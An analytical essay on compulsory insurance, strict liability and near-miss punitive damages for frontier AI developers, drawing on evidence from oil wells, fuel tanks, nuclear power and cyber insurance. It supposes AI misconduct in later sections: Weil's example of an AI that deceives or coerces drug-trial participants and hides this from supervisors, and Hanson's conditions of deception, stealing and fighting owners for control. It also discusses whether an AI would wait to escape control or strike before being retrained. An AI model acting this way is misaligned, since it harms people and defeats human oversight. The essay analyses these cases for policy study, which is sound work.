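In Shavell's model, insurance makes customers more careful because their premiums depend on the precautions they take. Real insurers can also leave the customer to pay the first part of any loss, send inspectors, or refuse cover until the customer changes its methods. Some cyber insurers will cover only companies whose staff need more than a password to log in. Trout suggests that an insurer could similarly require an AI company to adopt particular protections against malicious instructions hidden in the text its models read.

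Insurers gain from preventing accidents after they sell a policy, because each one prevented saves them a claim, but this gain is not always enough to make them invest in prevention. If one insurer pays for research that makes AI models safer, its competitors can offer cheaper policies to the same customers. An insurer with many small policies also has little reason to study each customer closely. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100m get far more attention.

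Insurers also care about what their customers owe, which can differ from the harm those customers cause. Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two sceptics of safety regulation through insurance, who found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information hidden. Destroying evidence of carelessness can save an insurer as much as preventing an accident. Strict liability reduces this incentive, because the insured company has to pay even if it was careful. Trout therefore prefers to combine compulsory insurance with strict liability.

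### A broad mandate or a narrow one?

Trout compares two kinds of insurance mandate for AI. A broad one would require many developers, and businesses that use their models, to insure against a wide variety of harms, with coverage limits of around $100m. Insurers could exclude whatever they liked. He expects this to fail because specialist insurers would compete for the new customers, charge too little, and wait to learn the right price from accidents. With so many customers, they would inspect few of them closely. They would also exclude catastrophes, where he thinks developers' incentives are worst.

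The largest developers would avoid outside insurers by using captives, which are insurance companies that a business owns to insure itself. Many large corporations have one. If a captive insured the $20bn company, the premiums would move from one part of the business to another. The captive could pay only what its parent had put into it or what other insurers had agreed to cover. It would also have little reason to impose an expensive precaution that its owner did not want.

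Trout prefers a narrow mandate. Only the few developers at the frontier would have to insure, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2bn of cover. Insurers could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cover from a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, would not count, and every insurer would need a high rating for financial strength. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell up to several hundred million dollars of such cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail for amounts much above $500m.

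Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurance company that its customers own. The mutual would return any surplus to its members and could borrow engineers from them. Each member would pay for the others' accidents, so each would have a reason to watch the others. If the developers did not cooperate, the state could make insurers provide the cover jointly through a compulsory pool, at a higher price. Trout thinks either arrangement would have a monopoly, so no rival insurer could use its safety research for free.

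An insurance monopoly could be harmful if developers were liable only for negligence. Courts often measure reasonable care by what the rest of the industry does, so a single insurer could keep claims down by keeping every developer's standards low. This is another reason why Trout favours strict liability.

The mutual would also start with very little money. If five developers each paid 6% to 10% of a $2bn limit, it would collect $600m to $1bn a year. Unless its members put in capital at the start, it would need two years at the higher rate, or more than three at the lower rate, to save enough for a single full claim. One flaw shared by several models could lead to several claims at once.

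Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund this research, and a mandate would create business for the industry. But his arguments against captives and small policies don't depend on who makes them. The $2bn figure is more doubtful. Suppose the insurer charged the $20bn company 10% of the limit, or $200m a year, and halved the price if the company took the precaution. The company would save $100m on the premium and about $100m on its own expected loss, still less than the $300m the precaution costs. The insurer could make the precaution a condition of cover, and the company would have to comply or close. But the precaution would save the insurer only $10m a year in expected claims, so it might not press very hard. Much of the case for a $2bn policy depends on Trout's assumption that safety efforts rise little further once the insured sum is large enough.

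### Who sets the sum?

Shavell's model assumes that the state knows how much harm an accident would do, which nobody knows for advanced AI. A legislature could set one figure for every frontier developer, but it would then apply equally to a company with a harmless model and one whose model could help design a virus.

Gabriel Weil has proposed requiring more cover from developers whose models have more dangerous capabilities. A regulator might ask for $1bn if tests found that a model gave no useful help with weapons or hacking, and $20bn if it could break into well-defended computer networks by itself. This would let small developers of ordinary models continue. But a developer might avoid a large premium if its model performed badly on the tests, so someone else would have to run them.

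The size of the insurance market limits what a rule could achieve. If the rule required $80bn, developers that needed cover for most of it could not buy it, so the rule would in effect ban them. If it required $20bn, developers with a strong record might be able to comply, but the cover would change fewer decisions. The $300m precaution pays for itself only if the company and its insurers together have at least $60bn to lose. With $20bn of cover, priced at the insurer's expected loss, the precaution becomes worthwhile for companies worth $40bn to $60bn, while poorer companies would still skip it and richer ones would have bought it anyway. Trout's $2bn would change the decision only for companies worth $58bn to $60bn, unless the insurer made the precaution a condition of cover.

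Lawmakers could deliberately require more insurance than anyone would sell. Supporters might say that a company should not run a risk that no insurer will cover. Trout considers stopping AI development this way a "pyrrhic victory". Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policies to build an American AI insurance market, which he thinks would speed up the adoption of AI. That depends on insurers being willing to sell the cover.

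### How could insurers price an event that has never happened?

Insurers usually set prices by counting past accidents. There have been no AI catastrophes to count, so insurers would have to model how one might happen. For a stolen model, they might estimate the chance that thieves get past the company's security in a given year, the chance that the thieves can use the model to attack a power grid, and the damage from a long blackout. If these were 5%, 10% and $100bn, the expected loss would be $500m a year. If the real chances were half as large at both steps, it would be $125m, so small disagreements about each step can produce very different premiums.

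Trout argues that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have thought of but cannot measure precisely, and badly with those they have not thought of. Life insurers, for example, had planned for a pandemic before COVID-19, while business-interruption insurers had not. He would therefore require the AI insurer, perhaps with government help, to search systematically for new threats.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell which AI developers are safer. They expect premiums to depend on simpler facts, such as a company's size and the industries that use its products. Trout partly agrees, but points out that even a crude premium makes a company pay for the scale of its activity. Such a premium works like the flat one in the $100bn example, which stops the activity that earns only $600m but does not persuade the company to take the precaution. If Schwarcz and Wolff are right, compulsory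 insurance would reduce the amount of dangerous activity much more reliably than it would make each activity safer.

The insurer could also charge a high price at first and lower it as evidence accumulated. A price far above the expected loss would raise more money for victims but end some useful projects. Under a mandate, the company would have to accept the price, find another insurer or stop.

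### Laws and bills

It is unclear whether any law or bill required AI developers to carry insurance by December 2026. Trout in 2025 and *AI Frontiers* in January 2026 both treated compulsory insurance as a step lawmakers had yet to take. Much of the American debate in 2026 was instead about when developers should be liable.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that the law does not focus on making companies liable for harm, unlike an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would go much further. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), people harmed by AI systems could sue developers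 for negligence or under strict liability, and contracts could not unreasonably limit those claims.

In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, a draft to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The Trump administration also favoured liability over new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks thought existing liability law would work better. Legal experts warned that few precedents settled who pays when an AI agent causes harm.

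The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, published a model bill for American states in July 2026. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. One stated reason is that such harm can be too large for any victim, or any business using the AI model, to absorb or insure. But strict liability alone does not ensure that a developer can pay.

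Insurance also depends on liability, because a liability policy pays only what the insured company owes. A draft report for California's government suggested in 2025 that insurance alone could make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected that insurance would probably not work without liability. SB 3444, a bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026, would create this problem. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) explains that the bill would protect frontier developers from civil liability for catastrophes, including those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or destroy $1bn of property. If a developer owed nothing for such a disaster, its liability insurer would owe nothing either, however much cover the law had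 made the developer buy.

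## Have such requirements worked in other industries?

Oil producers, petrol stations and nuclear power companies in the United States must prove in advance that they can pay for accidents. Most companies buy cyber insurance voluntarily, but insurers have sold it long enough for researchers to see whether it makes customers more careful. When insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard, Trout calls the result a net regulatory effect. Researchers agree that this sometimes happens but disagree about how often and under what conditions.

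### Oil and gas producers in Texas

An oil or gas well that has stopped producing can leak into groundwater unless its owner plugs it with cement. If the owner goes bankrupt before plugging it, the well becomes an "orphan" and the state has to plug it. In 2001 and 2002 Texas failed to collect about two-thirds of the fines it imposed on producers, most often because the company had closed and had no assets.

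Producers with a clean record could pay $100 a year instead of posting a bond, and most did, until a law passed in June 2001 ended this option. Producers then needed a bond of $2 per foot of well, or a single bond of $25,000 for up to ten wells, rising to $250,000 for the largest operators, though until 2004 they could instead pay a yearly fee of 12.5% of the bond. Nearly all bonded producers paid an insurer to provide the bond. If the producer closed and left pollution or unplugged wells, the insurer paid the state up to the bond's value. Unlike an ordinary liability insurer, it could then try to recover the money from the producer.

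Insurers usually charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value each year, but more than 10% to 15% if a producer was poor or had a bad safety record. A $25,000 bond therefore cost a trusted producer $250 to $625 a year and a risky one $2,500 or more. Insurers could also demand collateral.

Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) uses the timing of the change to measure its effects. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, from March 2002 onwards, and its renewal month depended on when it had first registered. A producer that renewed in February 2002 therefore had almost a year longer to comply than a similar one that renewed in March. Earlier studies had mostly compared states or industries, which differ in many ways besides their insurance rules. An earlier version of Boomhower's paper, in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015),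 covers 17,672 firms that produced oil or gas in Texas between 1990 and 2010.

The requirement pushed about 6% of producers out of the industry, on top of the roughly 10% that would have left that year anyway. Most were small, and they were more likely than other producers to have poor environmental records. According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left in the year the rule took effect, compared with 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, 7% left in each year.

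Small producers that stayed cut their output by about 5%, and many also gave up wells. In the year the rule took effect, 15.6% of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of producers passed to a new operator, compared with 9% in the years before and after. Most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks that production may have been doing more harm than good.

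| Outcome | Change after the requirement |
|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, left by departing producers | Down 65% (76% among the smallest four-fifths) |
| Violations of water-protection and well-plugging rules, per lease | Down about 24% |
| Blowouts (sudden losses of control over a well), per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

The evidence on departures is very strong. Departures jumped when the rule took effect, fell back twelve months later, and had followed the same pattern after a weaker bond rule in 1991. The evidence on pollution is weaker, because it comes mostly from comparing Texas before and after the change, and something else might have reduced pollution at the same time. Boomhower checked what other rules the state regulator introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found eight, most of them procedural. He also used Louisiana as a comparison, though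 its records are less detailed.

The fall in blowouts is surprisingly large, given how small the bonds were. A blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars, and an insurer that stood to lose $25,000 had little reason to prevent one. The requirement probably reduced blowouts mainly by driving out careless producers, though some other change may have contributed. Violations followed a similar pattern, falling among small drillers but barely changing among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

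The bonds did much less to provide compensation. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that they covered only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015. The state expected to spend $303m cleaning up the 6,000 wells then on its list, or about $50,000 each, while a producer with ten wells could meet the legal requirement with a bond of $2,500 per well. Taxpayers pay much of the difference. Congress has appropriated $4.7bn for old wells across the country, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a campaign group.

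The number of orphan wells in Texas fell at first. TIPRO (2023), an industry association, counted 9,372 in April 2016, 8,599 fewer than in 2002. The problem has since grown again. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, puts the state's bill at a record $202m and attributes it to more wells, deeper wells and higher costs. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* explains that the wells are also becoming more dangerous in some places, because companies now inject far more wastewater underground and it can rise through old wells.

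Companies can also avoid clean-up costs by selling old wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue American wells are often sold to low-revenue companies. These wells produce about as much after the sale as similar unsold wells, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. A small fixed bond does not prevent this, because the buyer can post one too.

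### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which in the 1980s were mostly bare steel. These tanks can rust and leak, and a leak that nobody stops can contaminate drinking water. Since the late 1980s, US federal rules have required tank owners to show that they can pay for at least $1m of damage per leak, through either private insurance or a state fund. When the rules were introduced, cleaning up a small leak typically cost far less, between $60,000 and $100,000.

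Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that charged every petrol station the same price, whatever the condition of its tanks. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund, so station owners there had to buy private insurance, which cost less if their tanks were safer.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this split as a natural experiment, following individual stations for 14 years. After Michigan switched to private insurance, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to neighbouring states that kept their funds. This avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400m in clean-up costs. Private insurers achieved this mainly by giving owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks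 before they leaked.

Comparisons of insured and uninsured companies often mislead because risky companies are keener to insure. That was not a problem in Michigan, where every owner, careful or careless, preferred the subsidised state fund while it existed and had to switch to private insurance once it closed. Federal deadlines for safer tanks reduced leaks in Michigan and the neighbouring states alike, so they don't explain the difference between them. Nor did Michigan switch because its leaks were already declining, since officials there expected a worse problem than other states had.

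Private insurance might have led owners to hide leaks to keep their premiums down, which would make the improvement look larger than it was. However, owners who failed to report a suspected leak faced a fine of $11,000 a day, and a hidden leak gets worse and more expensive with time.

Every station in the study had some kind of cover, so the study compares insurance priced by risk with insurance at a flat price. It is strong evidence that the pricing matters, but it does not show whether stations with private insurance were safer than they would have been with none. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) address that question more directly in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* They argue that fines after a leak fail because small companies escape them through bankruptcy, and that companies also ignore rules requiring them to manage the risk. According to Boomhower,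 they found fewer leaks in seven states after tank owners had to buy private insurance, but they had only statewide totals.

The libertarian Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* presents the Michigan findings and suggests that risk-based prices could help the 30-plus states that still had public funds. The study appeals to libertarians because private insurers outperformed a government scheme that made taxpayers cover private risks. But the insurers had customers in Michigan because federal law required the stations to have cover.

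### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

A nuclear accident could do far more harm than a leaking tank. In the 1950s, American power companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident might bankrupt them, and insurers would offer no more than $60m of cover per plant. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. The government promised to pay up to $500m beyond the insurance, and the law capped everyone's combined liability at $560m. A government study that year had estimated that the worst accident could destroy $7bn of property.

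Congress later replaced the government's promise with a charge on the industry, and the money now comes in two layers. The first is liability insurance: the owner of each large reactor site must buy $500m of cover, the amount required since January 2024. A pool of insurers called American Nuclear Insurers provides it. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country must contribute to the second layer, whoever caused the accident. Each owes up to about $158m per reactor for one accident, plus 5% if needed for legal costs, with no more than about $25m per reactor due in any year. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total a little over $16bn.

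The total is also the cap on liability, so if the damage is greater, the victims cannot sue the reactor's owner or its suppliers for the rest. Congress has promised to consider what else to do for them, which might mean charging the industry more or using taxpayers' money. In 2024 it extended the scheme to 2065.

After an accident that the regulator classes as extraordinary, reactor owners also give up the defence that they were not negligent, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. Owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident happens, which avoids the expense of a posted bond. But the money would arrive slowly, since at $25m a year each owner would take more than six years to pay its full share.

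Nobody has ever drawn on the second layer. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost the insurers roughly $70m. This record makes the effect of insurance on safety hard to measure. The insurers inspect plants and return part of the premiums if losses stay low. Each reactor owner would also have to help pay for a disaster at another company's plant, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. After Three Mile Island the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose staff inspect members' plants and compare them.

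But a federal regulator inspects the same plants and can shut them down, and the owners also feared that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power. All large commercial reactors in the United States come under the same insurance scheme, so there is no uninsured group to compare them with. Insurers may have made reactors safer, but the record would probably look much the same if the regulator alone had done so.

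Libertarians, including writers at the Cato Institute, have long criticised the cap on nuclear liability as a subsidy. Without it, an owner with enough assets would have to pay for all the damage it caused, and would either insure against this or risk more of its own money. The cap shifts that cost to victims and perhaps taxpayers. This makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is, and companies may build reactors that they would not have built if they bore the whole risk. Critics add that if insurers will not cover an activity in full, this is a sign that it may be too dangerous, and the government should not override the insurers' judgment.

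The size of the subsidy depends on how likely a very bad accident is. Suppose an accident would do $100bn of harm, of which the two layers would pay $16bn. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year, the uncovered $84bn averages $840,000 per reactor a year. If it is 1 in 10,000, the average is $8.4m. Published estimates also differ widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22m per reactor a year, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated roughly $600,000 in 2008.

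Defenders reply that victims get more this way than they would from a lawsuit against a single bankrupt owner. That is a good argument for the industry-wide charge but not for the cap, because the law could keep the charge and also leave the owner liable for everything above it. After the $100bn accident, the cap could save a company with $40bn in assets almost $40bn that would otherwise go to the people it had harmed. A company with only $5bn could pay at most $5bn of the uncovered $84bn even without the cap, so the libertarian objection is strongest when the owner is rich.

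Opponents have also challenged the cap in court, arguing that it deprives victims of property without due process. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1978, partly because victims had received more certain payment and Congress's promise in exchange. A rights-based libertarian might answer that the victims never agreed to the exchange.

### Cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that insurance against hacking and data theft is a discouraging precedent, because insurers have done little to improve their customers' security. Much of the checking consists of questionnaires that customers fill in themselves, and a company can give the right answers without being secure. Insurers also struggle to tell which precautions work, because attackers change their methods. After a breach, lawyers withhold information that insurers would need to learn from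 it.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives an example on the other side. It argues that precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, became standard because insurers grew nervous in the 2010s about cyberattack risks they could not assess. Insurers were probably not the only cause, since software companies and regulators also promoted multi-factor authentication. The two accounts are compatible, because an insurer can easily insist on one cheap precaution that it can check and still be unable to tell which of two customers is harder to hack.

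Trout accepts that insurers often fail to improve safety, but thinks that catastrophic risks are different. He argues that insurers can only help where companies' existing reasons to be careful are weak. A company that sells a faulty product or has frequent small accidents already has reasons to improve, because it loses customers and has to pay damages that it can afford, so insurance adds little. These pressures are much weaker when an accident is rare, enormous and harms mostly strangers. Managers also tend to ignore dangers that they have never seen.

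He finds several such weaknesses at AI companies besides their limited ability to pay. They are racing for market share, which rewards making models more capable before making them safer. Safety research is expensive upfront, and rivals can use the results. Young companies funded by venture capital also tend to attract overconfident founders.

These points make it plausible that insurers could do more good with frontier AI than they have with cybersecurity, but they don't show that insurers would succeed. Trout treats these as separate questions. The rarer an accident is, the less an insurer can learn about preventing it.

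### How does frontier AI compare?

In other industries, insurance seems to have improved safety most when insurers could see their customers' precautions and had many past losses to learn from. Requirements can also drive out small companies that could never pay for the harm they cause, but have less effect on large ones.

| Industry | Precautions insurers can see | Past losses | Customers | Effect on safety |
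|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas wells | Some, such as a producer's record of violations | Many | Thousands, mostly small | Better among small producers, little change among large ones |
| Fuel tanks | Most, such as the type of tank | Thousands of leaks a year | Many small businesses | Leaks down by more than 20% |
| Nuclear power | Many, through inspection | Very few serious ones | A few large companies | Unclear |
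| Cybersecurity | Some, such as login rules | Many, but attackers keep changing | Many, of all sizes | Disputed |
| Frontier AI | Some | No catastrophes | A few, mostly large | Unknown |

An insurer could check some of an AI developer's precautions about as easily as it checks a tank, such as whether the developer guards its models against theft, lets outsiders test them, and limits who can use their most dangerous abilities. It would have much more trouble judging whether a model will behave well in untested situations. Tank insurers know that fibreglass doesn't rust, but there is no comparable fact about the methods developers use to make models safe. Insurers would therefore probably do more to prevent theft than to prevent models from acting dangerously on their own.

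The lack of data on past losses is a bigger problem. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2010 that American fuel tanks had 6,300 new leaks a year. AI companies have faced plenty of claims over copyright and false statements, but insurers can learn very little from these about how often a model might help to cause a blackout or an epidemic. Nuclear insurers also sold cover with almost no past accidents to learn from, but they offered only $60m, with government backing. So far, insurers have mostly responded to their ignorance about AI by withdrawing cover. Allen cites a report from April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

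The Texas results also depended on having small companies to drive out. The producers with the least to lose did the most damage for their size, and larger, safer companies took over their wells. A similar rule for AI would mostly affect small developers, since a developer with $211bn to lose could easily afford the premium on any policy insurers are likely to sell. If small developers closed, their customers would move to larger ones, which would be an improvement only if the larger ones were safer. Nobody has shown that they are. The largest developers can spend more on safety, but they also train the most capable models, which could do the most harm.

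Having few customers might still help an insurer. A pool that covers five developers can send engineers to inspect each one, as nuclear insurers do with the plants they cover. An insurer can't closely inspect thousands of businesses that each pay a few hundred dollars a year.

Frontier AI also differs from fuel tanks in the size of the possible losses. The average tank clean-up cost $125,000, well within the $1m of cover that the law required, so the insurer paid for most of the damage and gained almost the full benefit of preventing it. An insurer that sold a developer $2bn of cover against a $100bn accident would gain only a fiftieth of the benefit of preventing it. Nuclear insurers are in a similar position, with $500m at stake in an accident that could cost many billions.

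## Can damages after smaller accidents deter catastrophes that no one could pay for?

Compulsory insurance can add only as much cover as insurers will sell, and nobody sells cover for a $1tn accident. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes charging developers for such a risk before a catastrophe happens, while they can still pay. Courts would award punitive damages in near-miss cases, which are lawsuits over accidents that caused harm the developer can pay for but were of a kind that could have been catastrophic. Victims would recover their own losses, and the developer would also pay for the uninsurable risk it took, even without the malice or recklessness that American courts now require for punitive damages.

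His standard example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug makes them ill, and they sue. The developer presumably thought the system would behave, or it would not have released it. It therefore had no good reason to be sure that a failure would be limited to one drug trial.

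Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives a numerical example. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10m in all. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn, which is an expected harm of $2bn. Each participant would receive $20m in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

### Weil's formula

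Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages for one plaintiff are

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA),

where

- N is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, meaning the probability of each one times its size, added together;
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages;
- CT is the total payable harm to expect from the developer's conduct;
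- EP is the extent to which precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the uninsurable risk;
- EA is the average of that figure over all the payable harms.

If a precaution halves both the plaintiff's expected harm and the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If it halves the plaintiff's expected harm but reduces the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1tn catastrophe, and the same weakness has a 5% chance each year of causing a smaller accident that does $200m of harm. N is then $1bn (0.1% of $1tn) and CT is $10m (5% of $200m). If the smaller accident happens, the victims' compensatory damages of $200m are 20 times CT. There is only one kind of payable accident, so EP equals EA, and the victims together receive 20 × $1bn, or $20bn, which is 100 times their compensatory damages.

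The award is so large because the developer pays it only about once in 20 years. A 5% chance of paying $20bn each year costs an average of $1bn a year, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

Weil defines CT as expected harm, but later suggests that a court need only calculate the payable harm the system has actually caused. Under the second approach, CT is $200m and the award is $1bn. His drug trial example works the same way, because the participants share the $2bn of expected harm once, however unlikely their own injuries were. A developer with a 5% chance of paying $1bn expects to pay $50m a year for a risk that costs other people $1bn a year. The larger award, based on expected harm, fits his aim, but it requires the jury to estimate how likely both the smaller accident and the catastrophe were.

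The last part of the formula reduces the award when precautions against the smaller accident would have done little to reduce the risk of the catastrophe. If a precaution that halves the chance of the accident reduces the chance of the catastrophe by only 5%, EP is 0.1. If EP averages 1 across all the accidents the developer could pay for, the $20bn award falls to $2bn.

But this reduction depends on a comparison with the developer's other accidents. If the $200m accident is the only kind the model might cause, its figure is the average, and the award stays at $20bn however weak the link. If there are two equally costly and likely kinds of accident, with figures of 0.1 and 0.9, their awards are $2bn and $18bn. The formula shifts damages towards the accidents most closely linked to the catastrophe, but the expected total remains $1bn a year.

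### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar rule in "Foom Liability", a 2023 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. "Foom" refers to a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson thinks this is less likely than many people do, but he wanted a policy that would be useful if the risk were high and impose little burden if it were low. He reasoned that for every such disaster there should be many similar incidents that end less badly, so giving developers a strong reason to avoid those incidents would also make the disaster less likely.

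He would make developers strictly liable, require them to carry insurance, and set damages at

D = (M + H) × F^N.

H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers would choose M (above zero) and F (above one). N is how many of eight conditions helped cause the harm. Seven concern the AI system, which may have been improving itself, acting as an agent, able to do a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceiving people, changing greatly in its values, fighting its owners for control of itself, or stealing other people's property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

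If M is $100m and F is 2, a $200m accident that meets three conditions costs the developer $2.4bn, and one that meets six costs $19.2bn. Because of M, an AI agent that stole just $1,000 and met four conditions would cost its owner about $1.6bn.

Juries would have an easier job under Hanson's proposal than under Weil's, because they would count conditions instead of estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Weil said on AXRP that Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil found Hanson's formula arbitrary. It gives every condition the same weight. Several conditions are also matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide, for example, whether a system was improving itself enough to count. Weil would welcome a simple formula that tracked the risk well, and thinks a legislature could make juries use it, but he doubts that anyone knows enough to write one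 yet.

### Which precautions would pay?

The precaution from the earlier worked example cost $300m a year. If it halved the 0.1% chance of the $1tn catastrophe, it would again reduce expected harm by $500m. Under ordinary strict liability, it would reduce expected liability by only $10m a year for a company worth $20bn and $100m for one worth $200bn, so neither would take the precaution. Near-miss damages could change both decisions. The table shows the award that Weil's formula gives, using expected harm for CT, and what each company would expect to pay. It ignores the $200m in compensatory damages.

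| Effect of the precaution | Award after the smaller accident | Expected yearly payment, company worth $200bn | Expected yearly payment, company worth $20bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | $20bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| Halves the chance of both accidents | $20bn | $500m | $500m |
| Halves the chance of the catastrophe only | $10bn | $500m | $500m |
| Halves the chance of the smaller accident only | $40bn | $1bn | $500m |

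A precaution that halves the chance of the catastrophe saves either company $500m a year, so both buy it. Insurance could not get the richer company to buy it, because with another $20bn of cover, halving the chance would save the company and its insurer only $10m more a year.

The last row concerns what Weil calls a Goodhart problem, in which a company improves a measure without improving what it stands for. A developer might remove the embarrassing small failures and leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. The formula prevents this for the richer company, because the award doubles when the smaller accident becomes half as likely, so the company saves nothing in punitive damages. The company worth $20bn cannot pay the doubled award, so it saves $500m a year by making small accidents rarer, and would spend up to that amount on a precaution that does nothing about the catastrophe.

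The judgment-proof problem therefore also applies to smaller accidents. The less likely the smaller accident is, the larger the award has to be. If its chance were 1% a year, the award would be $100bn, and the company worth $20bn would expect to pay only $200m a year. The company worth $200bn could pay the full award only if the chance of a smaller accident were at least 0.5% a year. Lawmakers could combine near-miss damages with a minimum-asset rule, but the required assets would have to cover the award.

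### Catastrophes without warning

If no smaller accident comes before a catastrophe, the developer never pays. Weil accepts this. He said on AXRP that the rule requires only a high chance of one near-miss case for each dangerous system, and that developers who expected such a case might prevent it and so never pay. But he agrees that if developers and their insurers are confident that near-miss cases are very unlikely, they will take too much risk and governments will need other policies.

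Developers might have reason to expect near-miss cases. An AI system could have a narrow goal, such as finishing a drug trial, and not care whether it was caught afterwards. Another might try to take control of computers or money before it was capable enough to succeed, and harm some people in the attempt.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that people who fear a sudden disaster should not expect these failures, because they think any system capable of escaping control would also be smart enough to wait until it was almost certain to succeed. It might not have to wait long. The commenter still thought near misses were likely. Weil replies that waiting is also risky for the system, because the developer may retrain it and change its goals. A system that expects this may act early and fail.

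Near-miss damages are best suited to risks that build up gradually, such as AI agents that break into more and more computer systems. They are much less useful against a virus that somebody designs with a model's help, since the first sign of it might be an epidemic. Nobody can yet say which kind of risk is more likely.

A company can also make small accidents harder to trace. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download its model. If a hacker uses a downloaded copy, the victims may be unable to prove which model he used, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own computers can keep records of its use. Causation rules therefore give developers an incentive to choose the riskier form of release. Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence partly offsets this incentive, because a jury may find the release itself careless, but that strict liability does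 not. A $20bn award would make the incentive much stronger.

### What would the jury have to decide?

Under Weil's scheme, the jury has to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. He suggests that testers could help by listing the ways a system might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if it could. If these are 10% and 1%, the chance of that catastrophe is 0.1%, and a $1tn loss adds $1bn to N. The total would be a minimum, because the testers might miss some possibilities.

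Experts for the two sides would give very different numbers. If the developer's expert put the two chances at 2% and 0.5%, N would be $100m instead of $1bn, and the award in the example would be $2bn instead of $20bn.

The jury must also estimate the risk as it looked when the developer trained or released the model. It may not raise that estimate because an accident has since happened, or lower it because the developer has withdrawn the model. Jurors who have just heard how a system deceived sick people may find this difficult. Weil thinks the way a system failed can still help them decide what the developer should have known, and argues that this puts them in a better position than a regulator who must set rules before anything has gone wrong.

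Weil has also argued, in a reply published by LawAI, a research institute, that liability works well when people disagree about how dangerous AI is, because courts wait for a real injury and need no prior agreement on the risk. That is true of compensatory damages, where the jury measures a loss that has occurred. For near-miss damages, the jury must choose a figure for N, which reopens the disagreement about risk.

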